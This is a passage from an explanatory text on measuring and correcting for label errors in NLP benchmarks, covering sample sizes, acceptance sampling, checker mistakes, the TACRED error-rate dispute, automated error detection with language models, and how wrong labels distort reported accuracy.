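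None of the papers gave any reason, statistical or otherwise, for its sample size. Many used a round number such as 100 or 200, and others used a percentage of the dataset, such as 5%. A percentage is a poor guide because precision depends on the number of items checked and hardly at all on the size of the dataset. Checking 5% of a 1,000-item dataset means checking 50 items, which is too few, while 5% of 100,000 is 5,000, which is probably more than anyone needs.

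Klie and colleagues advise inspecting at least 500 items, or the whole dataset if it is smaller, and publishing a confidence interval with the error rate. By that standard, Hauer and Kondrak's sample of 60 is far too small to estimate an error rate. But inspecting 500 items would have meant choosing 1,000 WordNet senses instead of 120.

### Drawing without replacement and drawing in groups

The binomial model assumes that the chance of success is the same for every draw. That would be strictly true only if the checker put each item back before drawing the next. Nobody checks the same item twice, so the chances shift slightly as the sample grows. The *hypergeometric distribution* takes this into account. If $K$ of the $N$ labels in a dataset are wrong, the probability of finding exactly $k$ wrong labels among $n$ different items is

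$$P(X = k) = \frac{\binom{K}{k}\binom{N-K}{n-k}}{\binom{N}{n}}$$

The top line counts the samples with $k$ wrong and $n-k$ correct labels, and the bottom line counts all possible samples.

Under the hypergeometric model, the binomial standard error is multiplied by $\sqrt{(N-n)/(N-1)}$, which falls to zero when every item has been checked. For 60 items out of 8,000 the factor is 0.996, so the intervals above are fine as they stand. Klie and colleagues use a rule of thumb that the binomial model is acceptable if the sample is less than a tenth of the dataset. For a larger share, the hypergeometric model can save a lot of work. Estimating an error rate of around 5% to within two percentage points takes about 456 items from a very large dataset but only about 313 from one of 1,000, such as the English development set of MCL-WiC.

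Drawing items in groups can make a sample less informative, because errors often cluster. For instance, an annotator who misunderstands a document may mislabel several names in it. A checker who draws single items at random from the whole dataset can ignore this clustering, because every combination of items is equally likely. It is often quicker to draw whole documents and check everything in them, but then the items no longer provide independent evidence.

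MCL-WiC's annotators made two items for each word, with one sentence in common. Suppose a checker draws 30 words at random, checks both items for each, and finds six wrong labels in 60, a rate of 10%. If the six errors are in three pairs, each probably due to a misreading of the shared sentence, the checker has really found three bad words out of 30. Bowyer and colleagues give a formula for the standard error that allows for such clusters:

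$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \sqrt{\mathrm{SE}^2 + \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{t}\sum_{i}\sum_{j \neq i}(y_{i,t}-\bar{y})(y_{j,t}-\bar{y})}$$

In this formula, $N$ is the number of items checked, $y_{i,t}$ is 1 if label $i$ in cluster $t$ is wrong and 0 otherwise, and $\bar{y}$ is the overall error rate. The sum is large when items in the same cluster tend to be wrong together. Here the ordinary standard error is 0.039 and the clustered one is 0.055, the same as 30 independent items would give, so checking a second item for each word did not make the estimate more precise.

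In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations, however, intervals based on this formula were still too narrow in small samples. Only a Bayesian model that represented the clusters explicitly did well at every sample size. A simpler fix is to estimate how many independent items the sample is equivalent to and use that number in Wilson's formula. The Statistics Canada article *A note on Wilson coverage intervals for proportions estimated from complex samples* extends the interval to surveys in this way. If the effective sample size is 30 instead of 60, the interval for a rate of 10% is wider (3.5% to 25.6% instead of 4.7% to 20.1%).

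Another solution is to count clusters instead of individual labels. Klie and colleagues do this for CoNLL-2003, counting a sentence as wrong if at least one name in it has a wrong label. This makes the arithmetic simple again, but it gives the share of faulty sentences, which is not directly comparable with a share of faulty labels.

### Passing or failing a dataset without estimating its rate

Dataset makers often need to know only whether a batch of finished labels is good enough to keep or should go back to the annotators, not what its error rate is. They can decide this with *acceptance sampling*, which the US military used in the 1940s to judge deliveries of equipment. The inspector draws $n$ items and accepts the batch if at most $c$ of them are faulty. Klie and colleagues propose using this method for annotation.

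To choose $n$ and $c$, the dataset maker first sets an error rate that is acceptable, $p_a$, and a higher one that is not, $p_r$. The next step is to set the risk $\alpha$ of rejecting a batch whose rate is $p_a$ and the risk $\beta$ of accepting one whose rate is $p_r$. A plan has to satisfy two conditions:

$$P(X \le c \mid p_a, n) \ge 1-\alpha \qquad\text{and}\qquad P(X \le c \mid p_r, n) \le \beta$$

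A program starts with $c = 0$ and searches for a sample size that meets both requirements. If there isn't one, it increases $c$ by one and searches again.

A dataset maker checking a batch of 1,000 labels might treat 2% wrong as acceptable and 5% as unacceptable, with at most a 5% risk of rejecting a batch at the first rate and a 10% risk of accepting one at the second. One plan that meets these limits is to inspect 245 labels and accept the batch if no more than eight are wrong. This plan rejects a batch with 2% wrong labels 3.5% of the time and accepts one with 5% wrong labels 9.9% of the time. Batches with error rates between 2% and 5% may pass or fail, and the dataset maker has to be willing to accept either result.

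With only 60 items from a large dataset, no choice of $c$ keeps both risks low:

| Accept if at most this many are wrong | Chance of rejecting a dataset with 2% wrong labels | Chance of accepting a dataset with 5% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 5% |
| 1 | 34% | 19% |
| 2 | 12% | 42% |

A sample of 60 simply cannot distinguish an error rate of 2% from one of 5%.

Stopping early saves more work. In *double sampling*, the inspector starts with a smaller sample and draws a second only if the first is inconclusive. For the batch of 1,000, Klie and colleagues' plan is to inspect 144 labels, accept the batch if at most three are wrong and reject it if more than nine are. Otherwise, the inspector checks another 144 and accepts the batch if no more than nine of the 288 are wrong. In *sequential sampling*, the inspector decides after every item whether to accept, reject or continue. Stopping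 early does not bias the decision here, because the inspector sets the stopping limits in advance and the calculation of the two risks accounts for them.

Klie and colleagues simulated these plans on two datasets with known errors, using the same acceptable and unacceptable rates as above. In CoNLL-2003, 6.4% of the sentences contain a wrong label, and in IMDB, a sentiment dataset, 2.0% of the labels are wrong. For comparison, they calculated how many items they would need to estimate the error rate to within two percentage points, assuming a rate of either 2% or 5%.

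| Method | Average number inspected, CoNLL-2003 | Average number inspected, IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence interval | 288 or 443 | 260 or 501 |
| Single sample | 278 | 305 |
| Double sampling with early stopping | 185 | 348 |
| Sequential sampling with a cap | 98 | 155 |

The reported overall saving in checking work is up to 50%. The methods save the most when a dataset's error rate is well above or below the acceptable limit. Sequential sampling saved even more on CoNLL-2003 because so many of its sentences contain annotation errors that a few items were usually enough to reject it, as nearly every simulated check did. On IMDB, where the error rate is close to the limit, double sampling took more work than a single sample.

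Acceptance sampling suits a project that produces labels in batches and can send bad batches back. It is less useful to outsiders such as Hauer and Kondrak, who can't return MCL-WiC to its annotators, and it gives no error rate for correcting a reported accuracy.

### When the checker is wrong

All these calculations assume that the checker judges every item correctly. The history of the relation dataset TACRED suggests how much can depend on that assumption. According to Klie and colleagues, its makers inspected 300 labels and estimated that 6.7% were wrong. If that means 20 labels, the exact interval is about 4% to 10%. Another team later inspected the whole dataset and found 23.9% wrong. At that rate, a random sample of 300 should contain about 72 wrong labels, and chance alone could not plausibly explain finding only 20.

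Klie and colleagues use this case to argue for larger samples. But if the makers drew their 300 labels at random, the two teams must have judged the labels differently, and that mattered more than sample size. Checking 3,000 labels in the same way would probably have given the makers much the same answer.

A checker can overlook a wrong label or object to a correct one. Let $e$ be the true error rate, $s$ the share of wrong labels that the checker catches, and $f$ the *false-alarm rate*, the share of correct labels that the checker calls wrong. The rate that the checker will find, on average, is

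$$a = e\,s + (1-e)\,f$$

Suppose 2% of MCL-WiC's 8,000 training labels are wrong, and a checker catches all of them but also flags 3% of the correct ones. The checker would flag the 160 wrong labels and about 235 of the 7,840 correct ones. False alarms would outnumber real errors because there are 49 correct labels for every wrong one. The apparent error rate would be 395 in 8,000, or 4.9%, more than twice the true rate, and about three in five of the flagged labels would be correct.

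A larger sample makes matters worse in one respect, because it narrows the interval around the rate at which items are flagged rather than the true error rate. With three of 60 items flagged, the interval is 1.0% to 13.9%, which contains the true rate of 2%. With 25 of 500 flagged, the interval is 3.3% to 7.3%, which excludes it.

If the checker's own error rates are known, one can reverse the formula:

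$$e = \frac{a - f}{s - f}$$

If the checker objects to 3% of correct labels ($f$) and catches every wrong one ($s$ = 100%), an observed error rate of 5% gives a true rate of 2.1%. Applying the same correction to both ends of the interval for 3 out of 60 gives a range from zero (the formula gives a negative number) to 11.3%. But someone has to measure $f$ first, for example by mixing in items whose labels are certainly correct and counting the objections. Three objections to 100 such items would put $f$ between 0.6% and 8.5%. Since the upper end exceeds the observed 5%, the checker could not be sure that the dataset contained any errors.

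A related method, *prediction-powered inference*, combines a cheap, fallible checker with an expensive, reliable one. Arawjo uses it to correct scores that language models assign. Suppose a language model checks all 8,000 labels and flags 5% as wrong. Experts then judge a random 200 of them and find 2.5% wrong, while the model had flagged 5.5% of the same 200. The model's figure was 3 percentage points too high, so the corrected estimate is 5% minus 3 points, or 2%. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 200 expert judgements. Arawjo's software does not make the correction with fewer than 15 human labels, and the accompanying advice is to use it only if the squared correlation between the model and the experts is at least 0.4. The correction is still needed when agreement is good. In Arawjo's simulations, which compared the scores of different systems, the risk of finding a difference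 that did not exist was highest, on many measures of agreement, when the model and humans agreed almost perfectly.

Hauer and Kondrak's check is more likely to have missed genuine exceptions than to have reported false ones, because they looked for reasons to dismiss the mismatches and did not recheck the matches. The rule of three assumes that they recognised every genuine exception in the sample. If they had recognised only half, the chance of reporting none would be $(1 - e/2)^{60}$, where $e$ is now the true share of exceptions. That chance falls to 5% when $e$ is 9.7%, so a report of no exceptions in 60 would be consistent with up to nearly 800 exceptions in the training set, almost twice as many as before.

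## Is it better to check random items or suspicious ones?

Hauer and Kondrak checked both random and suspicious items in MCL-WiC. They found one probable annotation error in 60 random items and three in 20 items picked from ESCHER's mismatches. The second was a *targeted check*, in which the checker picks items because their labels look wrong. Its rate of probable errors was nine times that of the random check, but it can't be used to estimate the error rate of the whole dataset because the items weren't chosen at random.

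Suppose 2% of a benchmark's 8,000 labels are wrong, 160 in all, and a checker has time for 200 items. A random 200 would contain about four of the errors, which gives an exact interval of 0.6% to 5.0% for the error rate. A program that ranks labels by how suspicious they look might put 100 of the errors among its first 200 items. The checker could then correct 100 labels, but would know only that at least 1.25% of the benchmark's labels had been wrong, and not whether the program had missed 60 errors or 600.

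A targeted check is therefore better for repairing a dataset, and a random check is better for deciding how far to trust it. Comparing figures from the two causes confusion, as happened with TACRED.

### Three error rates for TACRED

*Position-aware Attention and Supervised Data Improve Slot Filling* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2017) introduced TACRED, a dataset of 106,264 examples. Each example is a sentence with two marked phrases, such as a person and a city, and a label for the relation between them. The label is either one of 41 relations, such as birthplace or employer, or "no relation", which accounts for 79.5% of the examples. Crowd workers chose each label from a short list of relations that suited the two types of phrase.

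The paper's supplement, *TACRED Data Collection and Validation*, explains where the first error rate comes from. One of the researchers examined 300 sampled examples and judged 93.3% of the labels correct, with a confidence interval of 4.1% to 10.1% for the error rate. The supplement does not say what counted as wrong or whether the researcher could see the existing labels. If the researcher could see them, anchoring may have lowered the error count.

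The second figure, about 50%, comes from a targeted check. In *TACRED Revisited*, Alt, Gabryszak and Hennig (2020) ran 49 systems on the development and test sets and selected the roughly 5,000 examples that at least half of the systems got wrong. Linguists experienced in such annotation then checked these examples against the original guidelines. They revised 52.1% of the selected labels from the development set and 49.9% of those from the test set.

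In their study of annotation practice, Klie and colleagues cite Alt and colleagues as claiming that around 50% of TACRED is wrong. Alt and colleagues make no such claim, and they acknowledge that their selection favoured difficult examples. The linguists revised 960 suspicious labels in the test set, or 6.2% of its 15,509 labels. If every other label were right, the test set's error rate would be close to the original estimate of 6.7%, so Alt and colleagues' result is compatible with that estimate.

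Some of the other labels were wrong, however. Alt and colleagues also checked a control group, drawn from examples that at least 39 of the 49 systems got right, and revised the labels of 8.9% of the controls in the test set. This figure doesn't extend to the rest of the test set either, because they drew up to 20 examples for each relation. Only 20 of the 427 controls therefore had the label "no relation", which covers more than three quarters of the test set. All 20 kept their label, but a sample of 20 with no errors is compatible with an error rate of up to 14%. About 11,600 "no relation" examples lie outside the suspicious group, so anywhere from none to about 1,600 of them could be wrongly labeled. Nobody checked the examples that between 25 and 38 systems got right.

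The third figure is from *Re-TACRED*, for which Stoica, Platanios and Poczos (2021) had crowd workers relabel the whole dataset. Two workers labelled each sentence, and the researchers brought in others if those two disagreed. The new labels differ from the old ones in 23.9% of sentences, and in the abstract the researchers call all of those old labels incorrect.

But Stoica and colleagues also changed some of the definitions. The biggest change affects sentences in which both phrases refer to the same person, as with "Holly" and "her" in a sentence about Holly's jewellery line. The original guidelines had a relation for a person's alternate names, but pronouns are not names, so "no relation" was a defensible label. The new guidelines have an "identity" relation that includes pronouns. Such sentences make up nearly 10% of TACRED, and almost all of them must have changed label, since the old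 relations for alternate names and "other family" together covered fewer than 600 examples. This change may account for as much as 10 of the 23.9 percentage points. The old labels in these sentences were not annotation errors under TACRED's own rules.

Similarly, a relation that used to mean an organisation had its headquarters in a place now covers any branch or office there. Labels linking an organisation to a place increased by an average of 67.5%, and nearly all of the additions had previously been labelled "no relation".

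| Check | Items judged | What counted as a fault | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 300 sampled examples | One researcher judged the label wrong | 6.7% |
| Alt and colleagues | About 5,000 examples that at least half of 49 systems got wrong | Linguists revised the label under the original guidelines | About 50% |
| Stoica and colleagues | The whole dataset, apart from sentences they removed | A new crowd label differed, under partly new definitions | 23.9% |

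Chance cannot explain the gap between 6.7% and 23.9%, as the last section showed. The original papers show that the teams counted different things, which can explain it.

Even without the pronouns, the rate would be about 14%, still above the original interval. Wrongly typed phrases may explain part of the remaining gap. In a sample of 1,000 examples, Stoica and colleagues found that about 5% had the wrong type for at least one phrase, such as the Thomas More Law Center marked as a person. The original workers could not give the right answer in these cases because it was not on their list. A checker who accepts the best answer on the list will count fewer errors than one who doesn't. Mistakes in the new labels may also explain some of the gap.

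### How programs find suspicious labels

Alt and colleagues use disagreement among models, which is one of many ways to find suspicious labels. *Annotation Error Detection* (Klie, Webber and Gurevych, 2022) compares 18 such methods and divides them into flaggers and scorers. A flagger marks each label as suspicious or not, while a scorer ranks labels by how suspicious they are and the checker decides how far down the list to go.

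Some methods need no trained model and look for a phrase that recurs in the same context but has a different label in one place. This works well for parts of speech or names in news reports, where phrases often repeat, but it would find few errors in MCL-WiC, where few sentence pairs resemble each other.

Most other methods use a model's predictions. For example, a researcher can train a model on nine tenths of the dataset and use it to predict the labels of the remaining tenth. Repeating this for each tenth gives every item a prediction from a model that was not trained on that item. A label is suspicious if it differs from the prediction, and more suspicious if several different models agree on a different label.

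*Confident learning* also takes the model's confidence into account. It sets a threshold for each label, equal to the average probability that the model gives that label on items that have it. Suppose the threshold is 0.9 for T and 0.7 for F. The method flags an item labelled T if the model gives F a probability of 0.75, which is above the threshold for F. It does not flag an item labelled F if the model gives T the same probability, because 0.75 is below the threshold for T.

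In *Detecting Label Errors in Token Classification Data*, Wang and Mueller (2022) tested whether this extra information helps. They used 11 methods to rank the test sentences of CoNLL-2003, about 5% of which contain a wrong label. The best method scored each sentence by the lowest probability the model gave to any of its labels. Its average precision was between 0.40 and 0.44 in three experiments, where a random ranking would get about 0.05 and a perfect one 1. Ranking sentences by how many labels differed from the model's predictions gave an average precision between 0.32 and 0.34.

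*Item response theory* comes from educational testing, where examiners use it to estimate the ability of candidates and the difficulty of questions at the same time. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, treat language models as the candidates. The probability that the answer of model $m$ matches the gold label of item $i$ is

$$P(y_{im} = 1) = c_i + (d_i - c_i)\,\sigma\big(a_i(\theta_m - b_i)\big)$$

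Here $\theta_m$ is the model's ability, $b_i$ is the item's difficulty, and $a_i$ sets how steeply the probability changes with ability. The function $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, so the probability moves from $c_i$ for very weak models towards $d_i$ for very strong ones.

On a hard item with a correct label, weak models guess and strong models mostly match the label, so $d_i$ is close to 1. If the label is wrong, strong models find the right answer, which doesn't match the label. Land and Bikel fit the curve to each item twice, with $d_i$ fixed at 1 and then at 0, and flag the item if the second curve fits better. This separates hard items from wrongly labelled ones more reliably than counting the models that miss each item, since many models miss both kinds.

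### How much is a flag worth?

Land and Bikel applied their method to the answers of 114 models on seven benchmarks. Of the 874 items it flagged, 81% were mislabelled or "subjective", meaning no single answer was clearly best. Among the unflagged items, the figure was 3%. Ranking items by how many of the ten strongest models disagreed with the label worked almost as well, since 79% of the first 874 items were mislabelled or subjective.

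The 3% applies to a much larger group. The researchers fitted the curve to 19,164 items, so about 18,290 were not flagged, and 3% of those is roughly 550 faulty items. The flagged group contains about 710. On these figures, the method missed more than two in five of the faulty items.

Another problem is that Land and Bikel used GPT-5.4 instead of human checkers to decide which labels were wrong. GPT-5.4 gave its verdicts after weighing the judgements of several other strong models. An item is flagged when strong models reject its label, so if strong models share a mistake, the flag and the verdict will both be wrong in the same way. The 81% mainly shows that the method finds labels that strong models reject on closer inspection.

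An audit of cybersecurity benchmarks had a much lower success rate. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) flagged 1,140 questions on which most of their models disagreed with the gold label. A program that searched for evidence checked 998 of them. It confirmed 238 label errors (23.8%) and rejected 653 flags (65.4%) as false alarms. Berriche and colleagues state that the 23.8% is the precision of their flagging procedure, "not a benchmark-wide label-error rate". The confirmed errors make up 0.5% of the 48,662 questions in the eight benchmarks, but nobody checked the questions on which the models agreed with the label.

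In the third example, three lexicographers decided which labels to change. To choose items for them to review for lexEN, Philippov and colleagues ran eight variants of GPT-5.5 on the 4,917 items of the existing test set and flagged an item if at least six of the eight disagreed with the label. Two other systems helped to grade how strongly the disagreement pointed to one alternative sense, but could not flag items. The lexicographers reviewed the 363 flagged items, changing 211 labels and keeping 96. The other 56 items were left without a usable answer and were removed.

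| Check | Flagged items checked | Share found faulty | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alt and colleagues, test set | 1,923 | 49.9% | Linguists |
| Philippov and colleagues | 363 | 58.1% relabelled, 15.4% removed | Three lexicographers |
| Land and Bikel | 874 | 81% | GPT-5.4 |
| Berriche and colleagues | 998 | 23.8% | A program with web search |

These percentages can't be used to rank the benchmarks by quality because they depend heavily on the flagging rule. Requiring only five of the eight GPT-5.5 variants to disagree would have added 59 items to the lexEN review, and requiring only one system to disagree would have raised the total to 867. A looser rule would probably find more errors, but a smaller share of its flags would be right.

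### Combining the two kinds of check

A checker can have both a long list of errors and an overall rate by treating the flagged and unflagged items as separate groups, which statisticians call *strata*. The checker reviews some or all of the flagged items and a random sample of the unflagged ones, then weights each group's error rate by its share of the benchmark:

$$\hat{e} = \frac{N_1}{N}\,\hat{e}_1 + \frac{N_2}{N}\,\hat{e}_2$$

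Here $N_1$ and $N_2$ are the numbers of flagged and unflagged items, $N$ is their sum, and $\hat{e}_1$ and $\hat{e}_2$ are the error rates found in the two groups.

In the lexEN review, nobody checked the 4,554 unflagged items. Suppose the lexicographers had also reviewed a random 100 of them and found two wrong labels. They would then estimate that 2% of the unflagged items, or about 91, had wrong labels. Adding the 211 known errors would give about 302 in 4,917, or 6.1%.

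The lexicographers reviewed every flagged item, so only the unflagged group contributes sampling error. The exact interval for 2 in 100 is 0.2% to 7.0%, or 11 to 321 errors, which puts the overall rate between 4.5% and 10.8%. Counting the 56 removed items as faults too would raise the estimate to 7.3%, with an interval of 5.7% to 12.0%. This holds only if the reviewers also looked for unanswerable items in the control sample.

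The interval is wide because 100 items have to represent 4,554. If the purpose is to estimate the rate, the checker should spend most of the effort on the unflagged group. The table compares three ways to use the same 463 checks, assuming that the true error rates are 58% among flagged items and 2% among the rest:

| How the checks are divided | Errors found, on average | Standard error of the overall rate |
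|---|---|---|
| 463 at random from the whole test set | 28 | 1.1 points |
| All 363 flagged, 100 unflagged | 213 | 1.3 points |
| 100 flagged, 363 unflagged | 65 | 0.7 points |

Reviewing every flagged item finds by far the most errors but estimates the error rate slightly less precisely than a plain random sample. The third plan finds more errors than the random sample and estimates the rate more precisely. A random sample would need about twice as many items to match its precision. Flagging helps here even if the flags are often wrong, because it separates a small group with many errors from a large group with few.

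The same people should judge both groups, without knowing which group each item belongs to. A reviewer who knows that every item is under suspicion may be too ready to change a label. In the lexEN review, the tool highlighted the senses that earlier annotators and systems had favoured. Disputed items had two or more highlights, while most control items would have had only one, so reviewers could easily have told the groups apart unless the highlighting was turned off.

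### Can language models do the checking?

Language models are cheap enough to check every item in most benchmarks, which would remove sampling error. But the models would still make mistakes, and as the last section showed, false alarms can quickly outnumber real errors when most labels are right.

Suppose again that 2% of the labels on MCL-WiC's 8,000 training items are wrong. A model that answers 95% of the items correctly will disagree with about 152 of the 160 wrong labels and about 392 of the 7,840 correct ones, so only 28% of the labels it flags will be wrong. If the model answers 99% correctly, that share rises to 67%. Differences in model accuracy may therefore explain part of the gap between the results for lexEN and for the cybersecurity benchmarks. Philippov and colleagues used variants of a single leading model, on a task where the best models score around 95%. Berriche and colleagues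 used models ranging from GPT-5.4 down to some with 8 billion parameters, on questions whose answers can change as the databases behind them are updated.

Taking a majority vote does little to reduce false alarms when the models make the same mistakes. If three models were each wrong on 5% of items, and their mistakes were independent, a majority would be wrong on only 0.7%. But models make many of the same mistakes, and the three leading models tested on lexEN had a kappa of 0.932 with one another on broad senses, so combining their votes adds little to using one. The eight votes in the lexEN triage came from variants of one model, so they are probably even less independent.

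Models also miss an error when they make the same mistake as the annotator, because their answer then matches the wrong label. For example, lexEN corrected the label for *inherent* in "potentialities inherent in the souls of all our children". The old label was a sense that means present but "not readily apparent", and all three lexicographers replaced it with the sense of an essential characteristic. GPT-5.5 also chose the new sense, but Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 chose the old one, so a panel of only those two models would have missed the error.

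A model may also be a poor checker because it has learned the benchmark's mistakes. Land and Bikel tested models on preference items whose gold labels appeared to be wrong. One reward model, which is trained to predict which answer people will prefer, matched 78% of these labels, compared with 38% for similar models. Land and Bikel say that the model could have been trained on the benchmark's own data, or that its developers could have tuned it to do well on the benchmark.

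Models are still useful as checkers. Three lexicographers found 211 wrong labels in 363 flagged items, more than a random sample of that size from the same test set could plausibly have contained. But people still have to decide what to do with the flagged labels, and they can estimate how many errors the models miss only by checking a random sample of unflagged items by hand.

### When the correction is wrong

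A corrected label is also somebody's judgement. Stoica and colleagues accepted crowd workers who got more than 80% of the test sentences right, so an accepted worker could still make many mistakes. Assigning two or more workers to each sentence removes many of these mistakes, but not the ones the workers have in common.

Two corrections can also conflict because they follow different rules. Alt and colleagues' linguists labeled the person in a sentence about "a 60-year-old native of Potomac" as both born in that city and resident there. For a very similar sentence, Stoica and colleagues ruled that "native" indicates birthplace only. A system that answers "resident" would be right under one corrected version of TACRED and wrong under the other.

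CoNLL-2003 also has competing sets of corrections. Wang and Mueller took the 2019 corrections by Wang and colleagues as the truth when they measured how well programs find its errors, although Reiss and colleagues had since published a longer list. If a program flagged a genuine error that was only on the longer list, Wang and Mueller would have counted it as a false alarm.

Targeted corrections also tend to favour the models used to choose the items. Philippov and colleagues point out that the lexicographers could change a label only where the panel's answers conflicted with it, so every change moved the test set towards a reading given by at least one leading model. Wrong labels that matched the models' answers stayed in place and still raise the models' scores. To look for signs of this bias, the researchers compared the gains of models from outside the panel, including one released after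 the triage. A random check would not have this bias, because it can also find wrong labels that match the models' answers.

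## How do label errors change a reported accuracy?

A wrong label lowers a system's score if the system answers the item correctly, and raises it if the system repeats the annotator's mistake. If the system gives a different wrong answer, the label error doesn't affect the score.

*True accuracy* is the share of items on which a system's answer is in fact correct. Write $a$ for true accuracy, $r$ for reported accuracy and $e$ for the benchmark's error rate. Among the mislabelled items, let $g$ be the share that the system gets right and $h$ the share on which it repeats the wrong label. Correctly labelled items count the same way towards both accuracies, so the whole difference comes from the mislabelled ones:

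$$a - r = e\,(g - h)$$

Suppose 50 of a benchmark's 1,000 labels are wrong. On those 50 items, a system gives the right answer 30 times, the same wrong answer as the label 15 times and a different wrong answer five times. It loses credit for the 30 right answers and gains undeserved credit for the 15 that match the wrong labels, so its reported accuracy is 1.5 percentage points below its true accuracy.

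Because $g - h$ must lie between −1 and 1, reported and true accuracy differ by at most $e$. With 5% wrong labels and a reported accuracy of 86%, true accuracy is between 81% and 91%, whatever caused the errors. This assumes only that every item has a correct answer. For a disputed item such as *campaign*, true accuracy depends on whose reading is taken as correct.

The score understates true accuracy whenever $g$ is larger than $h$. In *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, Xu, Walder and Xu (2021) prove a version of this result, in which reported accuracy is a lower bound on true accuracy if, where the label is wrong, the system is more likely to give the right answer than any particular wrong one. They used it to argue that some models had already overtaken the average annotator at judging sentiment and inference. Their argument depends on that condition, which is hard to verify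 for a model trained on labels from the same annotators.

### Two possible answers

A word-in-context item has only two answers, so a system that gets a mislabelled item wrong must repeat the wrong label. Then $h = 1 - g$, and the difference becomes $a - r = e(2g - 1)$. For a system with a true accuracy of 90% on a benchmark with 5% wrong labels, the possibilities include these:

| Share of mislabelled items the system gets right | Reported accuracy |
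|---|---|
| 100% | 85% |
| 90% | 86% |
| 50% | 90% |
| 0% | 95% |

The score is 86% if the system's mistakes are independent of the label errors. The system is then right on 90% of the mislabelled items, just as it is elsewhere, and

$$r = a(1-e) + (1-a)e = 0.9 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.05 = 0.86$$

The 0.1 × 0.05 term is the credit for wrong answers that happen to match wrong labels. Such matches are rarer when there are more possible answers. If wrong answers and wrong labels were spread at random over the incorrect options, the same system would score 85.7% on a four-option test.

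The same arithmetic applies when medical researchers compare a new test with an imperfect diagnosis. In *The effect of uncertainty in patient classification on diagnostic performance estimations* (2019), McHugh, Snyder and Yager simulated a test that detects 97% of ill patients. After they made a random 5% of the reference diagnoses wrong, the test appeared to detect only 92.9%. They note that a test can look better than it is when it misclassifies the same patients as the reference does, but they consider this rare.

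Models probably repeat label errors more often on language benchmarks, where they often learn from labels produced by the same annotators. In Land and Bikel's test, Skywork-Reward V2, a reward model trained on 40 million pairs from public preference data, repeated 78% of the wrong labels, while similar models repeated 38%. On a two-answer benchmark with 5% wrong labels, those rates would make Skywork's score 2.8 points too high and the other models' scores 1.2 points too low, so equally accurate models would appear four points apart. The 38% may be unusually low, though, because the test's method picks out labels that strong models reject.

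### Correcting the score

If the errors are independent, one can solve the equation for true accuracy:

$$a = \frac{r - e}{1 - 2e}$$

If 5% of labels are wrong, a reported accuracy of 86% implies a true accuracy of (0.86 − 0.05) / (1 − 2 × 0.05), or 90%. This formula is a special case of one that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the general version, which has separate rates for rejecting right answers and accepting wrong ones, to answers graded by a language model. A grader that rejects 10% of right answers and accepts 30% of wrong ones overstates any true accuracy below 75% and understates any above it. When both rates equal $e$, this threshold is 50%, so independent label errors make any system with a true accuracy above 50% look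 worse than it is.

Independence between the system's errors and the label errors is a strong assumption, because mislabelled items are often hard and the system may struggle with them too. Suppose a system with a true accuracy of 90% gets only 60% of the mislabelled items right. With 5% of labels wrong, it scores 89%, and the formula adjusts this to 93.3%, which is further from the true accuracy than the raw score.

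*Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications* considers independence reasonable if the test and the reference work by different mechanisms. By that standard, the formula suits ESCHER better than LIORI, because ESCHER was trained on WordNet senses in SemCor, while LIORI was trained on MCL-WiC's own labels.

The error rate also has to come from somewhere, and a small check leaves it very uncertain. The next table puts both ends of the exact interval for $e$ into the formula, for a reported accuracy of 86%:

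| Wrong labels found | 95% interval for the error rate | Corrected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 3 in 60 | 1.0% to 13.9% | 87% to nearly 100% |
| 10 in 200 | 2.4% to 9.0% | 88% to 94% |
| 25 in 500 | 3.3% to 7.3% | 89% to 92% |

After a check of 60 items, a system with a reported accuracy of 86% could be mediocre or almost perfect. Without the assumption of independence, the range of possible true accuracies is wider, from 72% to nearly 100%.

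These ranges leave out the sampling error in the reported accuracy. If the 86% comes from 1,000 test items, that sampling error adds a standard error of about 1.2 points to the corrected figure, while the check of 60 labels adds about 2.5. Lee and colleagues give an interval that combines the two sources of error. In this case, checking more labels would narrow the interval faster than adding test items.

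Correcting a score for label errors can make it less accurate when there are few errors. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, cites work in epidemiology showing that a corrected estimate can have a larger average squared error than the raw one. If 1% of labels are wrong, a system with a true accuracy of 90% scores 0.8 points too low. Estimating that 1% from 60 items would give the corrected score a typical error of about one point, so it would be better to leave the score uncorrected.

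### The highest score for a perfect system

A system that answers every item correctly disagrees with every wrong label, so its reported accuracy is exactly $1 - e$. With 5% wrong labels, perfection scores 95%. If errors are independent, the correction formula can be written in terms of this ceiling:

$$1 - a = \frac{(1 - e) - r}{1 - 2e}$$

A system's true error rate is slightly more than the gap between its score and the ceiling set by label errors. If the ceiling is 95%, a system that scores 94% appears to be wrong 6% of the time but is really wrong about 1.1% of the time.

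Wrong labels matter more as systems improve because they account for a growing share of the apparent mistakes. Again with 5% wrong labels and independent errors:

| True accuracy | Reported accuracy | Share of apparent mistakes that are right answers |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 68.0% | 11% |
| 80% | 77.0% | 17% |
| 90% | 86.0% | 32% |
| 95% | 90.5% | 50% |
| 99% | 94.1% | 84% |

Most of the 70% system's apparent mistakes will be real, but most of the 99% system's will be annotation errors.

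*TamilEOT* (2026), a dataset for detecting when someone on the telephone has finished speaking, has an estimated label accuracy of 97.1%. Its best model scores 86.1%, so label quality is not what limits the score. By contrast, in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026), at least 3.5% of the test labels are contestable, and scores within that margin of the ceiling "cannot be told apart from a perfect model".

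A system can score above $1 - e$ only by repeating some wrong labels. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020) prove in *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* that no system can exceed this score, except by luck in a finite test, if the chance of each wrong label depends only on the item's true answer and the right label is more common than any particular wrong one. Under those conditions, the items contain no clues to which labels are wrong, and the best strategy is to answer correctly.

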